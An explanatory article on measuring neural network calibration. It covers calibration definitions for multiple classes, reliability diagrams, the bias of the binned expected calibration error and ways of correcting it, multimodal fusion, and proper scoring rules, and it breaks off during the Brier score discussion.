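# Measuring the reliability of neural network outputs: calibration estimates and the use of several sensory modalities

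## What it means for a model's confidence to be reliable

A neural network that classifies its input, such as a photograph or a laser scan of a road, usually outputs a probability along with its answer. The network is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the outcomes occur: of all the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8, the outcome occurs in 80 per cent. Whether the output deserves trust also depends on the input. Many systems combine several kinds of input, such as camera images, sound and text, partly in the hope that a fault in one will do less harm while the others stay intact. Assessing such a system therefore means checking both whether its confidence matches its accuracy and whether the extra inputs keep the output right when one of them fails. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a case where both matter: a self-driving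 car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its pedestrian detector has low confidence. That rule helps only if low confidence goes with a higher chance of error.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists long took W. E. Cooke's 1906 work for the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts, but according to Murphy's *The early history of probability forecasts* (1998), parts of the reasoning are older. The US Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks describes well-calibrated forecasts of this kind as ones that "mean what they say".

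### From an input to a probability

A classifier chooses among a fixed set of classes. For each input, the network computes a score for each class, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 0.29, 0 and 0 for three classes become (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) after rounding. Whatever the scores, the resulting numbers are never negative and add up to 1. Most papers call the largest one the model's confidence, but the calculation does not ensure that predictions made with a confidence of 0.4 are correct 40% of the time.

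Calibration is the missing tie. Write X for the input, f(X) for the vector of probabilities, and Y for the true class, coded as a vector with a 1 in the place of that class and 0 elsewhere. A model is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X),

where E stands for the average and the bar for "given". In words: gather all the inputs that receive one particular vector, and the share of each class among them equals that vector.

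Calibration is defined only for groups of predictions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single prediction of 0.7 is always off, by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, while ten such predictions are perfectly calibrated if seven of the events happen. Calibration also does not show which predictions deserve trust. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) notes that a calibrated model may output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for both an easy case and a hard one, so the output alone does not distinguish them.

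### Calibration and accuracy

If it rains on 30 per cent of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for deciding which day to carry an umbrella. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove more generally that a classifier is calibrated if it reports the true class frequencies given some summary of the input, however crude. A summary that keeps everything in the input gives the best possible classifier, while one that keeps nothing gives the same forecast every time, as in the rain example. A problem therefore typically has infinitely many calibrated classifiers, which differ in how informative they are.

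Suppose a network labels 1,000 images, gets 900 right, and assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every answer. Its accuracy may be excellent for the task, but its confidence implies 10 errors when it made 100. If a hospital used this network and sent a doctor only the cases with confidence below 0.95, it would send none. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported similar but less extreme overconfidence in the deep networks of the time.

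Miscalibration also leads to worse decisions when some errors are more harmful than others. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, the best rule is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why calibrated probabilities are useful in practice: when the relative harms change, the user can move the threshold without changing the model. If the probabilities are miscalibrated, an output of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance, and the user has to search for a good threshold again each time.

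### More than two classes

With two classes, one probability determines the other, so only one needs checking. Researchers use stronger and weaker definitions of calibration when there are three or more classes, and the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) illustrates what each definition implies.

**Top-label calibration** uses only the largest entry. Among all cases with a confidence of 0.4, the top class is right 40 per cent of the time. It does not matter which class was on top, or how the remaining 0.6 divides between the other two.

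**Class-wise calibration** applies to each class's predicted probability separately. Among all cases where class 1 receives a probability of 0.4, 40 per cent belong to class 1. Likewise, class 2 is the true class in 30 per cent of the cases where it receives 0.3, and the same holds for class 3.

**Canonical calibration** requires the equation above to hold for the whole vector of probabilities, and it implies both of the weaker properties. Among the cases that receive exactly (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), for example, the three classes occur 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) write in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* that a user can "fully trust" the probabilities of a canonically calibrated model but only "partly trust" those of a model with top-label calibration.

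A model can pass both weaker tests and fail the canonical one. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a classifier with six possible outputs, all equally frequent:

| Predicted probabilities | Top class | Actual class frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | class 1 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | class 1 | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | class 2 | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | class 2 | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) |
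| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | class 3 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | class 3 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |

The confidence is 0.6 in every row, and the top class is correct 60 per cent of the time on average, so top-label calibration holds. Class 1 receives 0.6 in the first two rows, where its actual frequencies of 0.5 and 0.7 average to 0.6, and the other predicted probabilities match the average frequencies in the same way. Yet in no single row do the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. In the second row, for example, the model gives class 2 a probability of 0.1, although that class never occurs there.

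Class-wise calibration does not always imply top-label calibration, although surveys often rank it higher. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 40 cases. Ten receive the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and three of them belong to class 1. Another ten receive (0.4, 0.6, 0.0), and five of those belong to class 1. The class-wise test pools these two groups because both give class 1 a probability of 0.4, and 8 of the 20 cases belong to class 1, exactly as predicted. The top-label test leaves out the second group, where 0.4 is not the largest entry, and pools the first with ten cases whose top prediction is 0.4 for another class. Of these 20 predictions, 7 are correct, which is 35 per cent rather than the predicted 40.

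The value of calibrating every class probability, rather than only the highest, depends on the use. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compare two outputs for the same road scene. Both give a 90 per cent probability that no creature is present, but one assigns the remaining 10 per cent to a person and the other to an animal. A top-label test treats these outputs as equal, though a self-driving car probably should not. With many classes, the same vector of probabilities rarely repeats, so a test set seldom has enough cases to estimate the class frequencies for each vector. Most published evaluations therefore test only the top label, which is also the only option when a model reports only its highest probability.

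Terminology varies between papers. Lane lists "confidence calibration" as a synonym for top-label calibration, and "strong", "joint" and "full" as synonyms for canonical calibration. Guo and colleagues require only top-label calibration to call a model "perfectly calibrated". *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) uses "top-label" only for a stricter version, which requires calibration within each predicted class.

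### Reading a reliability diagram

The standard picture of calibration is the reliability diagram. To draw one, sort the test predictions by confidence into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1. For each bin compute the mean confidence and the share of correct answers, then plot the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. A calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, apart from chance. A point below the diagonal means that the answers in that bin are right less often than their confidence implies, which is overconfidence; a point above it means underconfidence. (Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives the rule the other way round, which cannot be right with the axes drawn like this.)

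If the horizontal axis shows the predicted probability of one fixed event, such as rain or "class 1", overconfidence produces a different pattern. The predicted probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, so the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

Silva Filho and colleagues reprint an early example, 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of them gave a chance of rain between 40 and 49 per cent, and rain followed eight times, or 53 per cent. The point for this bin lies above the diagonal, which means the forecasts were somewhat too low. But with only fifteen cases, the standard error of that 53 per cent is about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between forecast and outcome, so this bin alone is not good evidence of miscalibration. The plain diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so readers cannot judge this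 uncertainty unless a histogram of the counts or a set of error bars is added.

The diagram can mislead if the bins are so wide that they hide detail or so narrow that each holds too few cases to estimate a frequency reliably. Some authors plot each point at the centre of its bin, which can move it off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width even for a perfectly calibrated model, so it is better to plot it at the bin's mean confidence. Lane adds that a point may lie on the diagonal only because the model is overconfident on one group of inputs and underconfident on another, and the errors cancel. The usual one-number summary, the binned estimate of the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between the points and the diagonal, so it has the same weaknesses.

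### Bias, variance and consistency

Testers estimate a model's calibration from a finite sample of cases with known answers, because they can't observe it directly. A different sample would give a different estimate. An estimator is the rule that turns the sample into a number. Its bias is the average estimate over many repeated samples minus the true value. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the number of cases grows.

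An estimation rule can be biased but consistent, or unbiased but inconsistent, as the rain example again shows. If the true chance of rain is 0.3, dividing the number of wet days by the number of all days gives an unbiased and consistent estimate. Wilks describes another rule, which the meteorologist Ed Epstein worked out in 1966, that combines the count with a prior opinion. If the prior opinion is that the chance is one half, and it carries the weight of ten days, then r wet days out of n give the estimate (5 + r)/(10 + n). This averages 0.4 after ten days, which is too high by 0.1, but 0.302 after a thousand, so the rule is biased but consistent. After ten days its variance is a quarter of the plain count's, and its mean squared error, the sum of the variance and the squared bias, is lower too, at 0.015 against 0.021. A third rule looks only at the first day and reports 1 for rain and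 0 for none. It is unbiased, since it averages 0.3, but inconsistent, because the estimate stays at 0 or 1 however long the record grows.

The same distinctions apply to calibration. Guo and colleagues observe that the share of correct answers in a fixed bin is an unbiased and consistent estimate of the true accuracy there. A calibration error computed from such shares may still be biased. Widmann and colleagues propose three estimators of one calibration measure, all consistent and two of them unbiased. The biased one averages a quantity over all pairs of test cases, including each case paired with itself. These self-pairs never contribute a negative amount, so they push the average up, but this effect shrinks as the sample grows because they make up a smaller share of the pairs.

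### Modalities, fusion and single-source faults

A modality is one kind of input. In *Multimodal Machine Learning*, Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017) start from the human senses and extend the word to any way in which something happens or is experienced, including through written language. A car's camera and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, are two modalities. Fusion is the step where a model combines modalities to make a prediction.

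*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a comparison of models for cancer analysis, sorts fusion methods by the stage at which they combine modalities. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed inputs before they enter the main network. Middle (or intermediate) fusion uses a separate network, called an encoder, to turn each modality's input into a vector of features, then joins the vectors. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each modality and combines the predictions by averaging, voting or using a further trained model.

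A late-fusion system can still run on one modality if the other fails, as *DecoratingFusion* (2025) notes for camera and lidar, but late fusion often performs worse because it combines the sources so coarsely. According to Baltrušaitis and colleagues, it ignores the low-level interactions between modalities, which early fusion can learn. Early fusion, however, typically needs inputs that line up in space, like a colour image and a depth image of one scene, according to *Early Intervention for VFM-based Multimodal Medical Image Classification* (2026).

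The need for calibration is clearest in late fusion. Averaging a probability of 0.9 from the camera with one of 0.6 from the lidar makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale.

These labels also vary between papers. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) uses "early" for joining the feature vectors of image and text, which is middle fusion in the scheme above, and "mid" for joining the class scores of two separately trained classifiers. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check what each system joins.

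A single-source fault is noise, loss, contradiction or deliberate perturbation that affects one modality while the others stay intact. Darkness, for example, disables a colour camera but leaves lidar and radar working. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, distinguish two kinds of information. Shared information reaches the model through more than one source, as when camera and lidar both register an object, so the model can still get it if one source fails. Complementary information, such as colour from the camera, comes through only one source and raises accuracy while that source works. Shared information makes robustness possible but does not guarantee it. Kim and Ghosh show that even a simple linear model with no error on clean data can put nearly all its weight for the shared information on one source and make large errors when that source is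 noisy.

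## The expected calibration error: how it is computed, why it is biased, how the bias is reduced

The calibration error of a model is the average distance between its predicted probabilities and the true frequencies of the outcomes at those predictions. To write it for the top label, let Z be the model's confidence in its answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibration error is

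E[ |E[Y | Z] − Z| ].

The inner average, E[Y | Z], is the true accuracy among all cases with confidence Z. Plotting it against Z gives the calibration curve, which is the diagonal of the reliability diagram if the model is calibrated. A test set does not give this curve directly, because two cases rarely have exactly the same confidence.

The usual estimate therefore pools cases with similar confidence into bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies the two problems with this: the averages within each bin contain sampling error, and errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin. Cancellation makes the estimate too low, while sampling error usually makes it too high.

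### Computing the binned ECE

The calculation starts from the bins of the reliability diagram. If bin k holds n_k of the n test cases, with mean confidence conf_k and a share acc_k of correct answers, weight each bin's gap by its share of the cases and add up:

binned ECE = Σ_k (n_k / n) × |acc_k − conf_k|.

For an invented test set of 1,000 cases, the calculation looks like this:

| Confidence bin | Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
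|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.028 |

The last column adds up to 0.066, so confidence and accuracy differ by 6.6 percentage points on average. This sum doesn't show that the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other four.

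Papers use the name ECE for several variants. Some variants average the squared gaps, which gives 0.00464 for the table, and then take the square root, which gives 0.068. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) chose squaring because it gives more weight to large gaps, and very poorly calibrated predictions tend to do the most harm. They also prefer to read the first E as "estimated", because the formula is computed on a sample and is not itself an expectation. A class-wise version calculates the error for each class's probability and averages the results.

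Computing the error also requires choosing a binning scheme. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence, as in the table, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases. According to Roelofs and colleagues, the most common setting is 15 equal-width bins. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) warn in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* that the binning scheme has a large effect on the result, so two published values are comparable only if they use the same scheme and similar numbers of cases.

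### Errors that cancel within a bin

Merging all five bins of the table into one gives a mean confidence of 0.831, an accuracy of 0.775 and a gap of 0.056. The predictions are the same, but the estimate drops from 0.066 because the underconfidence of the lowest bin now offsets some of the overconfidence in the others.

Binning can hide the entire calibration error. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.45 in half of all cases and 0.55 in the other half, while the event occurs in 5 per cent of the first half and 95 per cent of the second. Every prediction is off by 0.40, so the calibration error is 0.40. With five bins of width 0.2, both predictions fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6. The mean prediction in that bin is 0.50 and the event occurs in 50 per cent of the cases, so the binned ECE is 0, apart from sampling error. Collecting more cases does not help. Ten bins would separate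 0.45 from 0.55, but predictions of 0.51 and 0.59 would still share a bin, and their errors could cancel in the same way.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that no choice of bins guarantees a binned error close to the true calibration error. Given any set of bins and any model whose output varies continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, they construct a distribution of cases for which the binned error is 0 and the true calibration error is at least 0.49. They also prove that, with unlimited data, binning cannot increase the error. This is because the average of the absolute errors in a bin is at least as large as the absolute value of their average, and the two are equal only if all the errors in the bin have the same sign. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, binning therefore leaves the absolute version of the error unchanged,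 but it still lowers the squared version whenever the size of the error varies within a bin.

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) shows that the binned ECE can be obtained by using least squares to fit the test outcomes in each bin with a line parallel to the diagonal, then averaging the distance between these lines and the diagonal. Because each line stays the same distance from the diagonal, the binned ECE treats every prediction in a bin as wrong by the same amount in the same direction. It estimates calibration error poorly where that is far from true.

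Comparing each prediction with the accuracy of its bin, instead of averaging the predictions first, recovers little of the error that binning hides. Roelofs and colleagues note that this variant is never below the binned ECE, but in the example above it gives only 0.05, the distance from 0.45 or 0.55 to the shared rate of 0.50. It also gives a positive error even for a calibrated model whose predictions differ within a bin.

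The amount of cancellation depends on how often the calibration curve crosses the diagonal. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give an example with many crossings. The true rate is above the prediction by an amount c, then below it by c, and this repeats for m cycles. The squared calibration error is c², but the estimate from K bins is at most c²K/m. With c = 0.2, 25 cycles and ten bins, the binned estimate is at most 0.016, while the true value is 0.04. They add that standard classifiers typically have smooth or steadily rising curves, so such extreme cases are possible but not common.

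Kumar and colleagues looked for cancellation in a real network, VGG16, which correctly classified 64.3 per cent of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used 5,000 others to choose equal-mass bins, and measured the binned error on a further 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They conclude that earlier papers reported errors that were too low. However, finer bins each contain fewer cases, so part of such a rise can be sampling noise unless the estimate corrects for it.

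The cancellation between groups of inputs that Lane describes stays hidden however narrow the bins are, because E[Y | Z] already averages over all cases with the same confidence.

### Chance gaps that raise the estimate

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in a bin of 20 cases, with confidence and true accuracy both at 0.7. Then 14 correct answers give a gap of zero, but 12 or 16 would also be quite ordinary, and each gives a gap of 0.10. Because the formula uses the absolute value, a surplus of correct answers in one bin does not offset a shortage in another.

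The size of this effect follows from the normal approximation. The observed accuracy in a bin of n cases scatters around the true accuracy p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The average absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected gap of a perfectly calibrated bin is therefore about

√( 2p(1−p) / (πn) ).

For p = 0.7 this gives 0.08 with 20 cases, 0.037 with 100 and 0.012 with 1,000. If all the bins are like this one, the binned ECE has the same expected value, because it is a weighted average of the gaps. A perfectly calibrated model would appear off by 8 percentage points with 20 cases per bin. Halving this noise takes four times as many cases.

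Chance biases the estimate much less when the model really is miscalibrated. If the confidence is 0.9 and the true accuracy is 0.7, chance raises the observed gap about as often as it lowers it, and with 20 cases the average gap is 0.202 instead of 0.200. The bias is therefore largest for the best-calibrated models. Under these conditions, two models with true errors of 0 and 0.20 would get average estimates of about 0.08 and 0.20, so the difference between them would look smaller than it is.

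The formula also gives a rough check on a published value. A perfectly calibrated model with the confidences and counts in the table above would have an expected binned ECE of about 0.019. The value of 0.066 is well above that, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that the sampling bias of the squared version is at most K/n, where K is the number of bins and n the number of test cases. If the model is perfectly calibrated and its predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bias is about K/(6n). With 15 bins and 1,000 cases, this bias is about 0.0025, the same value that a constant gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy would produce.

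More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise, so the best number of bins depends on the model and the size of the test set. Chatterjee and Barber tried four rules for a sample of size n: ten bins, the square root of n, the cube root of n, and n/20, which leaves about 20 cases per bin. They applied these to four language models that classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and used a corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews as the true value. The n/20 rule gave values that were too high at every sample size. Ten bins worked well for only two of the four models. The square-root rule came closer to the true value as the sample grew, while the cube-root rule, which Futami and Fujisawa had proposed as optimal, still had a visible bias for two models.

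These results also show that the binned ECE is not consistent when the set of bins is fixed. As the test set grows, the noise disappears but the cancellation remains, so the estimate converges to a value that may be too low. It can converge to the true error if the number of bins also grows, but more slowly than the number of cases. Even then, no estimator is guaranteed to reach a given accuracy for every possible model. A later section discusses this limit together with the choice of measure.

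*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) splits the bias of its own binned estimator into three terms: a positive one for sampling noise, a negative one for cancellation, and one that arises because the estimator replaces each prediction with the midpoint of its bin. Using mean predictions, as in the formula above, avoids the midpoint error. The other two errors remain, and because they have opposite signs, they can offset each other and make a binned ECE about right by accident.

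### Measuring the bias on simulated models

To measure the bias of an estimator, one has to know the true calibration error, which is not available for a real network. Roelofs and colleagues got around this by simulating models. They began with published outputs of ten image classifiers, which combine four network designs with three datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet. The simulation then went as follows:

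1. Fit a smooth distribution to the classifier's confidences, and a smooth rising curve to its accuracy at each confidence.
2. Compute the true calibration error of this artificial model from the two fitted functions by integration.
3. Draw a test set of a chosen size: for each case, pick a confidence from the distribution, then mark the answer right with the probability that the curve gives at that confidence.
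4. Apply the estimator to the test set.
5. Repeat the last two steps 1,000 times and subtract the true error from the average estimate.

The artificial models resemble the real ones only roughly. For one CIFAR-10 network, the binned ECE was 6.7 per cent on the real outputs and averaged 8.4 per cent in the simulation. Across all ten classifiers, the difference between the real and simulated values ranged from 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. The ranking of the estimators is therefore more reliable than the exact size of each bias.

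A simulation of perfect calibration replaced the fitted accuracy curve with the diagonal and kept the realistic confidences. With 15 equal-width bins and 200 cases, the binned ECE was systematically far above the true value of zero. In a related simulation with 5,000 cases, it could still be 2 percentage points too high. With 200 cases, an average estimate of 12 per cent could come from a true error of either 5 or 8 per cent, depending on how the confidences were distributed. For every estimator tested, the bias grew as the true error shrank.

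All three estimators that use bins were less biased with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins, because the confidences of accurate networks cluster near 1. The distribution fitted to one CIFAR-10 network has a mean of 0.98, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and leave the lower bins nearly empty, which makes the accuracies measured there very noisy. On ImageNet, where the confidences are more spread out, the advantage was smaller but still consistent. However, equal-mass bins are wide where predictions are sparse, so errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin.

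Noise also limits what a small test set can detect. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues allowed a 5 per cent chance of calling a calibrated model miscalibrated, and asked how often each estimator would miss a real error. Detecting an error of 2 per cent required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10 per cent were reliably detectable. They therefore doubt training methods that try to reduce a calibration error computed on each small batch of, for example, 128 cases.

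The choice of estimator matters in practice because developers often try several recalibration methods on a trained network and keep the one with the lowest estimated error. Roelofs and colleagues compared three such methods: temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number; isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from old to new probabilities; and histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. For each of the ten classifiers, they determined the best method from fitted curves, as in the simulation, and checked whether an estimator would lead to the same choice. The standard binned ECE did for 3 of the 10 classifiers, and their own estimator, the monotonic sweep, did for 7. Both led to the wrong choice on the two ImageNet models.

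Ten classifiers are a small sample, and the standard of comparison was itself an estimate. Moreover, the fitted curves always rise, which the sweep assumes. The result is good evidence that a biased estimator can lead to a worse choice of method, but weaker evidence for the size of the sweep's advantage.

### Subtracting the expected noise

The effect of noise on a squared gap is easy to calculate. Let y be the true accuracy in a bin of n_k cases, ŷ the observed accuracy and s the model's confidence. The average of the squared gap over repeated samples is

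E[(s − ŷ)²] = (s − y)² + y(1−y)/n_k.

The last term, which is the variance of the observed accuracy, is the bias. Its exact value depends on the unknown y, but the data provide an unbiased estimate of it, ŷ(1−ŷ)/(n_k − 1). The division is by n_k − 1 because ŷ(1−ŷ) is on average too small by the factor (n_k − 1)/n_k. Subtracting this from every squared gap gives the debiased estimator:

Σ_k (n_k / n) × [ (acc_k − conf_k)² − acc_k(1 − acc_k)/(n_k − 1) ].

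The idea comes from meteorology, where Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker published it around 2012. Kumar and colleagues introduced many machine learning researchers to it and analysed how much data it saves.

For the table above, the squared gaps average 0.00464 and the corrections average 0.00095. The debiased value is 0.00369, and its square root is 0.061, compared with 0.068 before the correction. If the table described only 200 cases in the same proportions, the corrections would average 0.00492 and the debiased value would be slightly below zero. An estimator that is right on average for a perfectly calibrated model must be negative in some samples to balance those in which it is positive. Rounding negative values up to zero brings back part of the bias, and taking the square root adds another, smaller bias.

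The correction assumes that the test cases are drawn independently. It also requires at least two cases in each bin, since otherwise it divides by zero. It is exact if all predictions in a bin are equal, the situation Kumar and colleagues analyse, and nearly exact in narrow bins.

They ask how many test cases an estimator needs to get within 50 per cent of the true squared error, which they write as 𝓔², for a model that outputs B different probabilities. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the answers are:

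- the uncorrected estimator needs B/𝓔² cases;
- the debiased estimator needs √B/𝓔² cases.

The difference arises because the uncorrected biases are all positive, so B of them add up to roughly B/n. After the correction, the remaining errors are positive in some bins and negative in others, and their sum grows only like √B/n. With 100 bins, this is roughly a tenfold reduction. The proof requires that no bin be too rare, a condition that equal-width bins often violate. The advantage also holds only for rough estimates from limited data, because both estimators approach the truth at the same rate as the number of cases grows with everything else fixed.

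To test this, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated a CIFAR-10 network on 3,000 images and used its calibration error on the other 7,000 as the reference. They then drew smaller samples from the 7,000 a thousand times. The debiased estimates were closer to the reference on average, especially with 100 bins per class or small samples. With ten bins the results were more mixed, and debiasing mainly helped avoid very bad estimates. Since the model could output only a limited set of values, the comparison measures sampling error alone.

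Debiasing does not remove the error caused by cancellation. In the example with predictions of 0.45 and 0.55, the squared calibration error is 0.16, but if both predictions share a bin, the debiased estimate is practically zero however many cases there are. Removing the noise can even move an estimate further from the truth if the noise had offset part of the cancellation.

Most papers report the absolute version, whose bias has no such simple formula. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating it by simulation. For each bin, they draw many artificial accuracies from a normal distribution with mean ŷ and variance ŷ(1−ŷ)/n_k, then compute the average binned ECE across the draws. They estimate the bias as this average minus the original binned ECE, and subtract that estimate from the original. Kängsepp and colleagues replaced the random draws with numerical integration, which is faster.

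This method brought the estimates closer to the reference in tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but Kumar and colleagues call it a heuristic and offer no guarantee. A short calculation shows that it corrects too little when a bin is perfectly calibrated, which is the case that matters most. The observed gap is then only noise, and the artificial accuracies scatter around an observed accuracy that is itself noisy. Their gaps are on average √2 times as large as the original ones, so the method subtracts only √2 − 1, or 41 per cent, of the bias. For 20 cases at a confidence of 0.7, the expected error falls from 0.08 to about 0.05, although the true error is zero.

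### Adding bins while the curve keeps rising

The monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues deals with the choice of bins instead. It assumes that the true calibration curve never falls, so that a model is at least as accurate at higher confidence as at lower confidence. A dip in the observed accuracies must then be due to chance, which suggests that the bins have become too small. The procedure has four steps:

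1. Start with all cases in one bin.
2. Divide the cases into two bins of equal mass, then three, then four, and so on.
3. After each division, check that the accuracy does not fall from any bin to the next.
4. At the first fall, go back to the previous number of bins and compute the binned ECE with that.

The table above would fail the check in step 3, because accuracy falls from 0.60 in the lowest bin to 0.55 in the next. With 100 cases in each of these two bins, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Such chance drops are less common in a larger test set, so the sweep tends to use more bins when there are more data, and nobody has to set the number by hand.

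The assumption has some theoretical support. Roelofs and colleagues argue that a model trained to make the observed labels as probable as possible should have a rising calibration curve, given unlimited data. Most recalibration methods rely on the same assumption. The assumption may fail if the test data differ from the training data or if the model was trained for a different goal.

The two-value example shows both the benefit and the risk of the sweep. With predictions of 0.45 and 0.55 and true rates of 0.05 and 0.95, the event is more frequent at the higher prediction. Two equal-mass bins separate the predictions, so the sweep finds the error of 0.40 that the single bin had hidden. If the true rates are instead 0.85 and 0.15, each prediction is still wrong by 0.40, but the event is less frequent at the higher prediction. The sweep therefore stops at once, returns to a single bin and gives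 an error of zero.

In the simulations based on real classifiers, the sweep with equal-mass bins had the lowest bias overall, and its advantage was greatest in small samples. Its mean absolute bias was 0.347, against 0.504 for the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins, presumably in percentage points. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator was clearly better. The sweep averages absolute or squared gaps without subtracting anything, so its result cannot be negative and is too high when the true error is zero. It also tends to use too many bins for such models. With evenly spread confidences, it used more than the optimal four or fewer. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two estimators depends on how well calibrated one expects the model to be, but that either is better than the usual 15 equal-width bins.

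The two methods can be combined because one chooses the bins and the other corrects the noise within them. Kängsepp and colleagues tested such combinations on CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million artificial images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. The set is large enough that they could use a million images to estimate the true calibration curves very precisely, without assuming a simple formula for their shape. They trained three networks, recalibrated each with six methods, and then tried to estimate the remaining calibration error from test sets of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 images.

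All the binned estimates received the simulation-type correction, so they differ mainly in the choice of bins. The sweep estimated the calibration curve more accurately than 15 equal-mass bins did at the two smaller sample sizes. With 1,000 images, its average distance from the true curve was 0.0114, compared with 0.0133 for the equal-mass bins. With 10,000 images, the two were nearly equal. The 15 corrected bins were still among the best methods for estimating the total error, even though their curve was less accurate. Errors in the estimated curve can offset each other when they are averaged into a single number.

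Kängsepp and colleagues also chose the number of bins by cross-validation. They fit the lines in each bin on part of the test data, checked how well the lines predicted the outcomes in the rest, and kept the number of bins that did best. This gave a slightly more accurate curve than the sweep on average, but a less accurate estimate of the total error. For top-label confidence, the estimate was off by 0.0064 on average, compared with 0.0051 for the sweep.

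Choosing between recalibration methods remained difficult with every estimator. Kängsepp and colleagues ranked the six methods by estimated error and compared the result with the true ranking. The best estimator fitted a rising step function to the test data instead of using fixed bins. The correlation between its rankings and the true ones was only about 0.55 for calibrating one class against the rest, and about 0.66 for top-label confidence. When recalibrated models are all close to calibrated, the differences between them are small compared with the noise, so a lower estimated error is weak evidence that one is better than another. Newer estimators, such as *V-ECE* (2026), do not average gaps over bins.

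## Proper scores: calibration error as the gain from recalibrating

Binned estimators average the gaps between predictions and observed frequencies. Calibration error can also be defined as the amount a model's loss would fall if each prediction were replaced with the true frequency of the outcome among cases that receive that prediction. An estimator can then measure this drop in loss, and the direction of its bias can be known in advance. This works for losses that are proper scores, which a forecaster minimizes in expectation by reporting the true probabilities.

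### The Brier score and the log loss

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log loss is −log p if the event happened and −log(1 − p) if it did not. Testers average either loss over all cases, and lower values are better. Both are strictly proper, meaning that if the event has probability q, the expected loss is lowest only at p = q.

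Some natural-looking losses are not proper, such as the absolute difference |p − y|. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30, so a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by exaggerating.

For the Brier score, the loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise. Its expected value is therefore

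q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

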